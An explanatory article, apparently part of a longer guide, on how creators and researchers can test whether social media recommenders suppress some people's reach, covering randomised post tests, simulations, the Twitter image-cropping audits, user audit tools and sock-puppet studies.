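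Finally, the creator writes down a prediction and an end date, and shows them to someone else or posts them publicly. The prediction might be "After 12 weeks, in at least 10 of the 12 pairs, the post published under the male setting will have more impressions at 72 hours than its partner." The plan should also say what happens if two posts tie, if LinkedIn removes one, or if the creator falls ill, because it is much easier to treat a missing post fairly before knowing whether it would have supported the prediction.

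### Counting twelve pairs

The sign test is the simplest way to analyse the result. For each pair, the creator records which post got more impressions, but not by how much. If the setting makes no difference, the coin flip gives the winning post a 50% chance of having the "male" label and a 50% chance of having the "female" one. The test works however skewed the views are, and a single viral post can affect only one pair.

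Twelve pairs can come out in 4,096 equally likely ways. The male setting wins at least 10 pairs in 79 of these, and the female setting does in another 79. The probability of a result at least that lopsided in either direction is 158 in 4,096, or 0.039. This two-sided p-value is below 0.05, so 10 wins out of 12 is significant at the 5% level. Counting both directions makes sense because some people on LinkedIn lost reach when they switched.

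With 9 wins out of 12, the p-value is 0.15, and the prediction has failed. Adding a few more pairs because the result was close is another form of stopping when the numbers look good, though a creator who has spent three months on the test will be tempted to do that or to call the result "nearly significant". Checking after every pair causes the same problem. A creator who checked from the sixth pair onwards and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05 would have had about a 7% risk of a false alarm over the 12 pairs.

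The setting could still have an effect despite the p-value of 0.15. With a standard deviation of 1 and paired posts that are no more alike than any other two, this test has about a 69% chance of detecting a true quadrupling of views and only a 23% chance of detecting a true doubling. An 80% chance of detecting the doubling would require roughly 50 pairs.

The sign test needs so many pairs because it ignores the size of each gap. Comparing the average logarithm of views would bring the number down to 33 pairs, as in the table. Good matching can reduce it further. If the two posts in a pair tend to do well or badly together, with a correlation of 0.5, about 17 pairs are enough. The creator should choose between the two methods before starting and, either way, report the typical ratio within pairs along with the p-value. The ratio matters because a sign test gives the same p-value for ten narrow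 wins as for ten huge ones, even though their effects on someone's income would be very different.

### What the coin flips cannot fix

One post can affect the next. If Monday's post does well under the male setting, it may bring in new followers who then see Thursday's post, published under the female setting. This shrinks the gap between the two, so the test understates the effect. Two posts in the same week may also compete for the same readers, so one post's success takes views from the other and makes the gap look larger.

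Leaving more time between posts helps, but nobody outside the platform knows how long is enough. Suppose LinkedIn needed a month to respond to a new gender setting. Switching twice a week would show no difference, even if the setting mattered a great deal. The creator could switch monthly instead, tossing the coin to decide which setting comes first in each pair of months, but twelve pairs would take two years. A suspected penalty on a whole account, such as a demotion that lasts for several weeks after one protest video, raises the same problem because it would affect every post in that period.

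Switching the gender on a profile could itself reduce reach. A profile that changes gender twice a week is unusual, and a platform might treat it as a sign of a fake or stolen account. The placebo edits might not reveal this, since a system could react to a change of gender but not to a change of phone number. If reach falls under both settings once the test begins, the switching may be the cause, though it could also be an ordinary slump.

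Even a clear result applies only to one account during one period. If a consultant finds that the gender setting has no effect, a nurse with a different audience might still find one. When readers can see the change, as with a new name or photo, even a perfectly randomised test measures their responses combined with the software's.

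## Telling the algorithm apart from the audience

If a creator runs the coin-flip test with two names and photos instead of a hidden gender setting, and posts under one identity reach far more people, the gap is probably not due to chance. The ranking system may have favoured that identity, or viewers may have preferred it and the system responded to their preference. The creator can't tell which from view counts alone, because a recommender that responds to viewers' reactions can turn a slight preference into a large gap.

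### How one percentage point becomes a large gap

A platform might show every new post to 100 people and then, for each viewer who engages with it, such as by liking it, show it to 20 more people in the next round. If 5% of viewers engage, the post keeps reaching 100 new people each round. If 6% engage, it reaches 120 people in the second round and 144 in the third, and its audience keeps growing by a fifth each round. After ten rounds, the post with 5% engagement has reached 1,000 people and the post with 6% has reached about 2,600. The platform applied the same rule to both posts, but the one with a 20% higher engagement rate reached about 160% more people.

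Now suppose that 6% of viewers engage with both posts, but the platform shows one creator's post to only 16.7 new people per engaged viewer instead of 20. That post also stays at 100 viewers a round and ends with 1,000. Its view count in every round is the same as when fewer viewers engaged, so a creator could not tell the two cases apart even with a perfect record of views.

In principle, a creator could use engagement rates to tell whether the audience or the platform caused the gap. The rates would be 5% and 6% if the audience caused it, and 6% for both posts if the platform did. But the creator would need about 8,000 viewers per post for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, and these two posts have 3,600 viewers in total.

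Real posts grow less steadily, since engagement usually falls as they reach strangers.

### Simulations with bias in either place

Creators tend to blame unequal reach on recommendation and moderation, while platforms tend to blame viewers. *The impact of users' homophily and recommendation biases on social network inequalities* (Ionescu, Hannák and Pagan, 2023) simulates a platform where bias from users and bias from recommendations can be switched on separately. The simulation has 1,000 users and 50 creators, and a quarter of each group belong to a minority. Every creator has a fixed quality score. In each round, the platform recommends one creator to each user, with probability proportional to one plus the creator's follower count. A user follows the recommended creator only if they rate that creator above everyone they already follow.

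Biased users add one point to the quality of creators from their own group and subtract one point from the quality of other creators. This is a form of homophily, the tendency to favour similar people. A biased platform cuts minority creators' chances of being recommended by a fixed proportion.

In this model, bias in the recommendations produced more inequality between the groups than bias among the users did. But minority creators also ended up with fewer followers when the platform ignored group membership and only the users were biased. Majority users outnumber minority users three to one, so majority creators gain a lead even though majority users are no more partial to their own group than minority users are. Recommendations based on popularity then increase that lead.

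When the recommendations were biased, reducing the number of biased users made the inequality worse, probably because minority users' loyalty to minority creators had partly offset the platform's bias. Boosting minority creators could equalize the two groups' average followings, but it created other inequalities that harmed majority creators.

The comparison between the two kinds of bias depends on how strong the researchers made each one. They made the users' bias so large that a biased user rates an average creator from their own group as highly as someone from the other group who is better than about 98% of creators. The model therefore shows that either kind of bias can produce a gap on its own, but it can't show which matters more on TikTok or Instagram.

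A gap can arise even when neither the platform nor the viewers are biased. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar model with 100 creators, no groups, and users who all agreed on which creators were better. It counted an outcome as fair to a creator if they ranked at least as high by followers as by quality. The least fortunate creators got a fair outcome in only 57% of runs with popularity-based recommendations and 58% with random ones. A user who has already found a better creator will not follow a slightly worse one, so a creator's success depends partly on whom each user happened to see first.

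Jaoua and colleagues' remedy was to control the order in which users saw creators. They assigned five of their 49,500 users to each of the 9,900 ordered pairs of their 100 creators, so as many users saw creator A before B as saw B before A. After these two rounds, follower counts matched the creators' order of quality exactly, from 990 for the best and 985 for the second-best to 495 for the worst. Every creator then got a fair outcome in at least 80% of runs, and users were no less satisfied.

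The remedy worked less well on a platform that already had a history. When the researchers started the simulation from real film ratings, its advantage disappeared once they included about 5% of the rating history, and with much more history it did worse than recommending by popularity. Some unfair results were permanent. For example, if everyone already follows the best and third-best creators, no recommendation can win followers for the second-best. These results assume that users share the same tastes and only follow a creator who is better than any they have already seen, which may not be true of real viewers. Still, they suggest that a creator's low reach today may reflect past bad luck that an impartial system has preserved.

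Simulations have an advantage over real feeds here because researchers can see the eligible posts that the system did not show as well as those it did, as *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) notes. But the paper's simulation, like many others, leaves out ways posts spread outside the recommended feed, such as shares.

### Gender in an Instagram network

In 2018, Ana-Andreea Stoica and colleagues at Columbia University studied how recommendations amplify a difference between groups. They collected data on about 550,000 Instagram users, 54% of them women, from before Instagram began suggesting accounts to follow (Martineau, 2018, *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*). They treated likes and comments as connections. Men favoured other men's photos by a factor of 1.2, and women favoured other women's by a factor of 1.1.

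The researchers then ran two common methods of suggesting contacts on this network. The Adamic-Adar index favours people who share many contacts with the user, and gives extra weight to shared contacts who have few others. The other method, a short random walk, picks a contact of a contact. Women were 48% of the users with at least ten connections, but only 36% of those whom Adamic-Adar would recommend at least ten times and 30% of those whom the random walk would. Among the 0.1% whom the methods recommended most, women's share was 26% and 28%. (Martineau words some of these figures as percentages of women, but the charts that The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) describes show women's share of the users at each level.)

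If men and women had favoured their own sex equally, women should have gained from being the majority. Men's stronger preference for men outweighed that advantage, and the two methods widened the gap because they build on existing connections. Stoica and colleagues also proved a version of this in a mathematical model. In the model, a smaller group receives a smaller share of connections than its share of the population because some people decline to connect across groups. The group's share falls further when some new connections come from a random-walk recommender.

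Neither method was Instagram's own, which is secret. Women's Agenda nevertheless summarised the study as showing that men on Instagram "were far more likely to be suggested to new users". According to Horta Ribeiro (2022), the mathematical result also depends on a specific recommender and strong assumptions. Both methods suggest accounts to follow, while creators mostly worry about how a feed ranks their posts. The study is good evidence that ordinary methods can amplify an existing gender gap, but it doesn't show how much Instagram's system did so.

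### How a system responds to a trait it never reads

The methods in the Columbia study had no information about gender. They used only the connections between people, which differed between men and women. A ranking model can acquire a proxy in the same way, without anyone choosing one, by learning which posts viewers engage with.

Differences in topic, for example, can create a gap in reach between men and women even when viewers don't care who wrote a post. Suppose that on the imaginary platform, posts about software get 6% engagement and posts about nursing get 5%, whoever writes them. If 70% of men's posts are about software and 70% of women's are about nursing, a man's post will reach about 2,100 people on average and a woman's about 1,500. Comparing posts on the same topic would show no gap.

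Sometimes even posts on the same topic get unequal reach. *Authenticity and exclusion* (Akpinar and Fazelpour, 2024) simulated a network of researchers using components of Twitter's published recommender. Majority and minority researchers were equally interested in professional posts but had different interests outside work, such as music or sport. Minority researchers' professional posts still became less visible. When majority users ignored a minority colleague's other posts, the recommender treated this as a lack of interest in the colleague and showed them less of that person's research too. Minority researchers whose interests were closer to the majority's lost less visibility.

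Akpinar and Fazelpour chose the strength of these interests themselves and did not let users follow or unfollow anyone during the simulation, so the size of the effect on a real platform is unknown. Still, the mechanism could easily mislead a creator whose professional posts get the same reactions as a colleague's but reach fewer people. They might conclude that the system is using their identity when it is using their engagement history.

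A post's text can also be a proxy, as language models' choices among posts from X have already shown for gender. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect for politics in a similar test. Left-leaning authors' share of the recommendations was about nine percentage points higher than their share of the available posts. The models chose posts mostly by their topic and by how polarised and toxic they were.

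The effect for gender was much weaker. Claude chose fewer posts by women than their share of the pool, while Gemini and GPT-4o Mini chose slightly more. Gemini had favoured posts by men in the earlier test, where authors had stated their own gender. The direction of the gender effect may therefore depend on the model, the posts, and how researchers determine authors' gender. In *Polarization by Default*, other language models inferred gender from people's profiles and posts.

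LinkedIn's statement that it does not use demographic information therefore rules out a formula that uses gender as an input, but not these proxies or the effects of viewers' prejudice. Leaving out the data can also make bias harder to correct. To boost a group that its system disadvantages, as Ionescu and colleagues did in their simulation, a platform would need to know who belongs to that group.

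### Is it the platform's bias?

Suppose viewers engage with a woman's posts 5% of the time and with a man's equally good posts 6% of the time, and the system has merely responded to this difference. People disagree about whether the algorithm is biased in this case.

Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, call a ranking unbiased if it puts the candidates with the best expected outcomes first, regardless of their group. If the outcome is engagement, the system in this example is unbiased by this standard. The main argument for the standard is that a recommender exists to show people what they want to see. A platform that corrected for prejudice would have to decide which preferences to override, and it may not be able to tell from its data whether a viewer dislikes immigrants or finds an accent hard to follow. Corrections can also lower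 the ranking of creators who did nothing wrong.

The opposing argument is that the platform chose to reward engagement and how steeply to reward it. If reach were proportional to engagement, the man's post would reach 1,200 people when the woman's reached 1,000. Under the compounding rule, his post reaches 2,600. One can blame the audience for the first 200 extra views and still hold the platform responsible for the other 1,400.

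Augustin Chaintreau, the Columbia study's senior author, similarly told Martineau that he wanted algorithms to "correct their own tendency to magnify the bias already there". In an interview with Mock (2018) for *How algorithms pick winners and losers*, Stoica said that fixing wider social inequality was perhaps not an algorithm's job, but that an algorithm should at least not make it worse.

This compromise is reasonable, but it requires a baseline. The Columbia researchers could compare their recommendations with a network that had grown before Instagram suggested accounts. Most creators today have no such comparison. Proportional reach is also only one possible standard. Popularity grows through word of mouth too, so the gap might not stay at 20% even without a recommender.

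Some unequal outcomes come from neither a biased algorithm nor an uninterested audience. Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral but reached fewer women than men. Younger women cost more to advertise to because many advertisers compete to reach them, so an algorithm that tried to keep costs down showed the advertisement to more men. Ordinary posts also compete for space, though without bidding, so a creator whose viewers are in high demand may lose reach for a similar reason.

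### What outside observations can add

Jaoua (2025) writes in *Fairness in Social Media Platforms* that feedback loops make it hard to tell whether a pattern comes from the system or from its users. Creators can still collect evidence that makes one explanation more likely.

If a creator's posts get as much engagement per impression as comparable posts that reach more people, a weaker audience response is less likely to explain the creator's lower reach. But the system chooses who sees each post, and that affects the engagement rate. For example, if the system shows a post to everyone who has at least a 5% chance of engaging, one creator might have 1,000 potential viewers with a 20% chance and 1,000 with a 6% chance, while another has 2,000 with a 6% chance. Their engagement rates would be 13% and 6%, although the system applied the same threshold to both. This is one reason Ibrahim and Girmay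 did not treat the higher engagement they found for some political content on TikTok as proof for or against suppression.

Averages over several creators can be just as misleading, because one channel can dominate them. *The Gender Gap in Science Communication on TikTok and YouTube* (Eizmendi-Iraola, Peña-Fernández and Morales-i-Gras, 2025) compared five leading male and five leading female science creators on each platform. On YouTube, the men had 96.9% of the views, but the women got one like for every 21 views and the men one for every 46.8. The women's higher rate came mostly from one channel, Physics Girl, which had 81% of their views. Without it, the women got one like per 44 views, almost the same as the men, so the averages are weak evidence that YouTube was holding back women whom viewers liked more.

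Roth and colleagues developed a more rigorous version of this comparison. If a ranking is unbiased by their definition, candidates in one position should do at least as well on average as those just below them, whatever group each belongs to. They tested a now-retired LinkedIn algorithm that was used to notify members about jobs. Across about 193,000 jobs, men ranked just below women had better outcomes than those women at all ten positions tested, and the difference was significant at eight. The algorithm was underrating men, as its internal scores confirmed. The test can miss a small bias, and in a feed it would also have to account for the extra attention that higher positions get. Creators can't run it because they don't see where their posts ranked or which posts were next to them.

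**Followers and non-followers.** Followers have already chosen the creator, so they are less likely than strangers to be put off by an accent or a name. If a creator's posts reach fewer followers but get the same reactions from those they reach, the platform is more likely to be the cause. This isn't conclusive, because the system may have stopped showing posts to followers who lost interest, leaving only the keen ones to react. A loss of reach only among non-followers could come from a block on recommendations or from prejudice among strangers.

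The timing of a gap in reach between two posts does not settle whether the algorithm or the audience caused it. A gap that appears before many people could have reacted suggests that the platform gave one post a smaller first audience. If the imaginary platform started one post with 50 viewers instead of 100, that post would have half the other's reach from the first round. But a real system predicts reactions before anyone sees a post, so viewers' responses to a creator's earlier posts can also reduce the first audience. A gap that opens gradually is no clearer, because the algorithm can cause that too. The platform that allowed only 16.7 new viewers per engaged viewer still treated both posts equally in the first round.

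A creator can show two versions of a post to volunteers outside the feed, assign the versions at random and compare the responses. If the volunteers prefer one version, the audience could be part of the explanation, though the algorithm might still add its own bias. Without this check, a creator can easily attribute too much to the algorithm. Dost describes an experiment on TikTok with 16 fictional musicians who differed mainly in gender and age. The young women got more views and likes, which the study attributes to TikTok's algorithms, but viewers who preferred young women could have produced the same result.

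Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna (2023) measured users' preferences more directly. For *Discrimination in the Formation of Academic Networks*, they created fictitious Twitter accounts for economics PhD students who differed in gender, race and university, and studied which ones real users followed. All three traits made a difference, according to the American Economic Association's *Bias in academic networking* (2025). This shows that users discriminate when they choose whom to follow, but it doesn't measure how much a recommender later magnifies those choices.

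Measuring that requires control over who sees each post. Mummalaneni (2026) reports a field experiment on Twitter in which some users' posts were shown to others more often, to study how the extra engagement affected what those users did next. A platform with that control could show men's and women's posts to random audiences of equal size, record the reactions, and compare them with the reach its ranking system normally gives those posts.

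## Pooling evidence across many users

A creator whose view counts vary a lot might need 630 posts to detect a 25% change in reach, and publishing that many could take four years. A group of 63 creators who each published two posts a week would have 630 in five weeks. A large group is also harder for companies to ignore, and its members can try cases that none of them would think of alone, repeat one another's tests, and notice whether the people affected have something in common.

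Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases of what they call everyday algorithm auditing and divided the process into four stages. Someone notices a problem during ordinary use (initiation) and tells others about it (awareness raising). Users then suggest explanations and test them (hypothesising and testing). If the audit reaches remediation, the company changes something, the press or the courts take up the matter, or users find a way around the problem.

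More participants do not guarantee better evidence. From about 2011, many small business owners suspected that the review site Yelp hid their good reviews after they declined to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forums and attracted a lot of publicity, but their lawsuits failed for lack of scientific evidence. Reviews could disappear for other reasons, such as Yelp's filter classifying the reviewer as fake. Booking.com guests had no way to talk to each other on the site, yet many noticed separately that a hotel given the lowest mark in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10. Any guest could confirm this by entering the lowest marks on the review form, and Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1.

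Shen and colleagues also point out that a single example is sometimes enough evidence. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas", nobody needed to show how often it happened, because it should never happen. Claims of unequal reach are different, since one post that did badly is weak evidence without many others to compare it with.

### The Twitter cropping tests

In 2020, Twitter cropped photos for the timeline using a model that predicted where people would look first. It built the preview around the highest-scoring point. That September, a researcher named Madland posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague, and the preview showed only Madland, who is lighter-skinned. He swapped the two sides of the image, and the preview still showed only him.

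Thousands of users joined in. One put Senator Mitch McConnell and former president Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, the tester swapped the two men's ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer told them that the cropping did not use facial recognition.

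Swapping the sides and swapping the ties were good controls because each ruled out another explanation, but every test used the same two men. The model always crops the same image in the same way, so if a thousand people repeat a test with that image, they have still tested only one pair of faces. A tiny difference in scores also decides the whole preview, which makes a slight preference look absolute.

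One user tried to get around this by running 92 trials on faces from a research collection, and the model picked the Black faces more often. Twitter had run its own tests before adopting the model, with 200 trials for each comparison. Twitter wrote in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that its analyses had shown no racial or gender bias so far, but that it should have published its method earlier.

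Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, then ran a much larger test for the company. For each comparison, they drew 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photos, joined each pair side by side, and recorded which person the model's highest score fell on. With no preference, each group would win 50% of the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the differences from that baseline, which correspond to these shares:

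| Comparison | Group the model favoured | Share of pairs it won |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

The model did favour white people, as users had reported, but by far less than the best-known examples suggested. Users had also reported cases in which it chose men over women, but on average it favoured women.

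The earlier tests were too small to show reliably whether the algorithm favored white faces. If it truly favored them 54% of the time, a test with 200 trials would detect the bias only about one time in five, and a test with 92 trials about one time in nine.

The background may also have affected the results. The user's 92 trials had a plain white background, while most of the celebrity photos had dark ones, against which lighter skin stands out more. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately instead of joining the pairs, the preference for white men became a preference for Black men, and the preference for white women shrank. The preference for women over men remained. Yee and colleagues call the contrast explanation speculative, but two careful users could have reached opposite conclusions about race by laying out their images differently.

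Even the large test is less precise than its margin of error of about one percentage point suggests. The 10,000 pairs reused the same photos many times, including those of only 213 white women, and the margin accounts only for chance in how the photos were paired, not in which celebrities were in the collection.

Users had also complained that the model cropped women's photos to their bodies. In January 2019, the preview for a news article about two men and two women cut off both women's heads. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photos of each sex and found that about three in 100 previews missed the head, usually because the model had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. The sample was small, but it suggests that the news article's preview was not typical.

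By May 2021, Twitter was showing photos of standard proportions in full on its phone apps, and users could see how a photo would look before they posted it. The company concluded that cropping was "a decision best made by people". This change made sense whatever the exact size of the bias. That August, *Twitter’s racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find* (Collier, 2021) reported that the cropping model had also learned to ignore people with white or grey hair, headscarves or wheelchairs. Twitter's first tests had not covered any of these groups.

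*Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) lists the cropping tests among the cases in which users got a company to change. It also notes that Elon Musk disbanded Twitter's AI ethics team after taking over the company. Users who found a similar problem today might have nobody at the company to test it on 10,000 pairs of images.

### Tools that give users more structure

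Users often lack the skills, time and resources to test an algorithm systematically, as AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* notes. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built the web tool IndieLabel to help users audit Perspective API, software that publishers use to score how toxic a comment is.

Comparing Perspective's scores with one person's opinions would normally require that person to rate thousands of comments. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains how IndieLabel reduces this to about 20. The user rates each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The 20 comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the border between toxic and nontoxic. IndieLabel then uses collaborative filtering to predict how the user would rate the rest. Perspective's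 training data records how individual people rated comments, so the tool can find people whose ratings resemble the user's and predict that the user would probably rate other comments as they did.

The user then picks a topic, and the tool shows where Perspective's scores differ from the predicted ratings. The user reads examples, selects the ones that seem wrong and writes a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

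Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool. They found problems that experts had already reported and some that had received little attention. For instance, Perspective missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed. Participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when it was used as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether. The tool's predicted ratings can also be wrong, so a gap between a predicted rating and Perspective's score may be the tool's mistake, and users have to read the comments before reporting them.

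Lam told Stanford HAI that the same approach could work for a system that ranks a social media feed. It would need a suitable set of posts and the system's scores for them, which creators cannot normally get. The results would show where a user disagrees with the ranking, not whether the ranking treats two groups of creators differently.

*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for auditing image generators. The tool places the results of two prompts side by side, offers examples from earlier audits, and shows which topics other users have covered. In a trial, 45 students wrote 164 reports, 74% of which compared different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

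The examples helped students start, and those who looked at more of them reported more problems for each prompt they tried. But students who looked at many examples often submitted direct variations on them. One student who had just seen "professional hairstyles" compared with "unprofessional hairstyles" reported on professional and unprofessional headshots. Although the tool showed which topics were neglected, race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups.

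Deng and colleagues also asked 84 other people to check the reports. On average, about 80% of them understood why the reporter found a result harmful. In a few cases, the whole research team understood the harm but most of the checkers did not, perhaps because few of them belonged to the affected group. Deciding by majority vote could therefore exclude reports that only a minority can make. The checkers judged whether a report made sense, not whether the pattern would appear again with new pictures.

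Newer tools use AI for part of the work. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people look for failures in shopping chatbots, both with and without the help of AI assistants that suggested tests, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With the assistants, the share of attempts that produced a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks. But people often accepted the assistants' assessments and drafts with few changes, and the suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next. If thousands of creators used the same assistant, their reports might agree because of the assistant.

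### An audit that began with families' worries

Users can also supply the question for an audit that researchers carry out. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether YouTube steers Kyrgyz children towards Russian, the language of the former imperial power. Members of the research team had earlier spent about eight months with 15 families in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan. Caregivers blamed YouTube for their children's preference for Russian, and 70 of the 74 videos the researchers saw children watch were in Russian. After one family blocked popular Russian bloggers, the children watched almost everything in English.

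The families wanted to know whether YouTube was responsible and what they could do about it. The children found videos through the homepage, the search box and the suggestions next to a video, so the researchers tested all three. They used sock puppets, in this case automated browsers running in Kyrgyzstan, and had research assistants label the languages in 10,741 different videos.

On the homepage, new users in Bishkek got about as many Kyrgyz videos as Russian ones. The results were similar in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. The team tested search with 144 popular terms and their translations into both languages. Even with equal numbers of Russian and Kyrgyz searches, the odds that a result was in Kyrgyz were about an eighth as high for children's topics as for adults'. Terms with the same spelling in both languages, such as the Cyrillic for "TikTok", returned mostly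 Russian videos.

In the third test, each browser played ten videos and then followed YouTube's recommendations for eight steps. After ten Kyrgyz children's videos, Kyrgyz was at first the most common language, but by the eighth step both English videos and videos without words had overtaken it. Browsers that had played Kyrgyz videos for adults kept getting mostly Kyrgyz, as did those that had played Kyrgyz videos for adults and then for children, as if a parent had handed over a phone. Families can therefore try sharing a device to keep getting Kyrgyz recommendations without YouTube's help.

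The audit supports the families' belief that YouTube makes it hard for children to stick to Kyrgyz videos. The evidence that it favours Russian in particular is stronger for search than for browsing, where English and wordless videos overtook Kyrgyz ones. Escher and colleagues argue that a shortage of Kyrgyz videos is not the cause, since two channels alone offer over 1,300 hours for children. But YouTube could have plenty of Kyrgyz videos and still recommend others because more people watch them. The study does not identify the mechanism, and its description of the pattern as colonial does not depend on whether anyone at YouTube intended it.

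The team tried the same method in Algeria, where they expected YouTube to favour French. It mostly recommended recitations of the Quran, and the researchers could not interpret this without knowing more about what worried people there. A Kyrgyz cartoon maker could not have shown from a low view count that the problem affected Kyrgyz children's videos in general.

### What donated data adds to screenshots

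Most evidence from crowds of users consists of screenshots that people chose to take and post. In data donation, users give researchers copies of their own platform data. They may download the records a platform keeps on them, or install a browser extension that records what they see. Shen and colleagues mention an audit of Google Search that combined such an extension with a survey.

Donated data includes the ordinary cases that nobody would bother to screenshot. A year of a creator's statistics shows whether 200 views on a video is unusual for them, which a single screenshot can't show. Researchers can also apply the same definition of a drop in reach to every creator, instead of relying on each creator's own judgment.

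Viewers can donate data too, which may be more useful for studying bias because a recording of their feeds also shows when a creator's post was absent and what appeared instead. Researchers could count how often each of two creators' posts appeared in the feeds of people who follow both. That would remove one large difference between the two audiences, though these followers may still react more warmly to one creator than to the other.

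Donated watch histories leave out videos that the system offered but the person skipped, and even a complete recording of a feed leaves out the candidates that the system rejected. Donors are also volunteers, and AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* points out that outsiders cannot build a representative sample because only the platforms know who their users are.

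### Who takes part and what spreads

Reports from volunteers can make a problem that affects two groups equally look as if it mainly affects one. Suppose that reach halves in a given month for 10% of female creators and 10% of male creators. If 5,000 of the women and 500 of the men see a call for examples, it could collect 500 reports from women and 50 from men. The tenfold difference would come entirely from who saw the call. To compare the groups, the organisers would need to know how many women and how many men saw it and had nothing to report.

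People tend to publish only surprising results, and the most striking of these then spread furthest. People are more likely to share an image in which the model always picks McConnell than 92 trials with a mixed outcome. During a wave of complaints such as the one about TikTok in January 2026, people also learn from each other what to look for, so later reports are not independent of earlier ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) sees surveys and interviews with users as a way "to paint a rough picture" of problems that auditors can then investigate. Auditors could sensibly use a hashtag full of complaints in the same way.

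A campaign can also change what it is trying to measure. Some TikTok users who believed that the app suppressed LGBTQ+ creators and people of colour deliberately watched and commented on those creators' videos. This may have helped the creators, but the extra engagement would have made any suppression harder to detect. If supporters rush to like every post in a test, the posts may reach more people even though the system is biased against their author. Hostile viewers may have the opposite effect, reducing a post's reach when the system isn't biased.

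### A register of every test

Shen and colleagues found that users in all four of the cases they studied closely had trouble keeping track of each other's findings, and they suggest that some participants act as "synthesizers" who summarise results so far. A shared register could handle much of this tracking and summarising for creators. Everyone would sign up before starting, follow the same protocol and report the result whatever it was.

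Suppose the 63 creators want to know whether LinkedIn's gender setting affects reach. Each runs the coin-flip test with five pairs of posts. The organisers calculate one average difference per creator, so that one person's five pairs don't count as five people. If the setting changes every creator's reach by 25%, and views vary as much as in the earlier example, the group has about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the effect differs a lot between creators, the group needs more creators.

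The coin flips also remove much of the bias from self-selection. People who sign up may be angrier at LinkedIn than most, and their reach may already have fallen, but the test compares each creator's posts under one setting with their own posts under the other. Their anger cannot by itself bias that comparison, provided they put the same effort into both. The result may still not apply to people unlike the volunteers.

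People who drop out can still distort the result. Imagine that 100 creators register, 60 report back, and 40 of those had more reach under the male setting. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But if 10 of the missing 40 had also done better under the male setting and the other 30 under the female setting, the full result would be 50 to 50. A register lets the organisers see that 40 results are missing and ask for them, and it lets readers judge how much those results might matter.

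The register should record enough detail for someone else to repeat each test. interface's *Auditing recommender systems* calls for the same in formal audit reports. The industry practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to know which areas an audit had covered and whether they could reproduce its findings after a fix. For creators, this means saving the posts, coin flips, times and original statistics, and noting anything that went wrong.

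The organisers should keep the list of participants private until all the data has been collected. Otherwise supporters could boost the posts, and the platform could treat the accounts differently. The organisers can still publish the protocol and the number of registered tests at the start, so that everyone knows how many results to expect.

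## What formal external audits do differently, and what they found

A group of creators with such a register would have a stated method and a known number of results, as formal auditors do, but they would still see the recommender only through view counts. Auditors mostly work from the viewer's side. They set up accounts or collect pages and record what the system shows, so they can see which posts appeared in place of a missing one.

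### Accounts made for the test

Older sock puppets follow a script, such as watching every video with a certain hashtag to the end. They are easy to control but behave unlike real people. In some newer audits, a language model decides what each account does. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 AI agents on X for 24 days from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election. Each agent had one of 14 personas, with a fixed age, gender, location and political outlook. For each post, the agent decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

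Each persona had 80 accounts, all with the same instructions. The researchers randomly gave some of these accounts a different age, gender or location on the profile, while the agent kept acting on the original persona. This is hard to do with real users, because any difference between men's and women's feeds may also reflect what those men and women have clicked on.

The agents saw posts more than 200,000 times in total. X's For You feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological Following feed. Left-leaning posts got no significant boost overall, and right-leaning agents saw fewer of them in For You than in Following.

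Changing an agent's age, gender or location made almost no difference on average. But individual personas showed about twice as many statistically significant effects as chance would produce, in different directions. About half of these effects are probably false alarms, and it is hard to tell which ones. The results are mixed, like those of the LinkedIn swaps, but this experiment tested how a viewer's stated gender changes the feed, not how an author's gender changes a post's reach.

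Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, tested for direct use of gender by creating 2,240 fictitious job seekers, in pairs, on China's four largest job boards in 2020 and 2021. The two job seekers in each pair had the same education, experience, current job and desired job, and differed only in gender and a matching name. Both logged in at the same moment, and the researchers recorded the recommended jobs before either had clicked on anything. The job seekers then applied to their top ten recommendations in each of three later rounds, two weeks apart.

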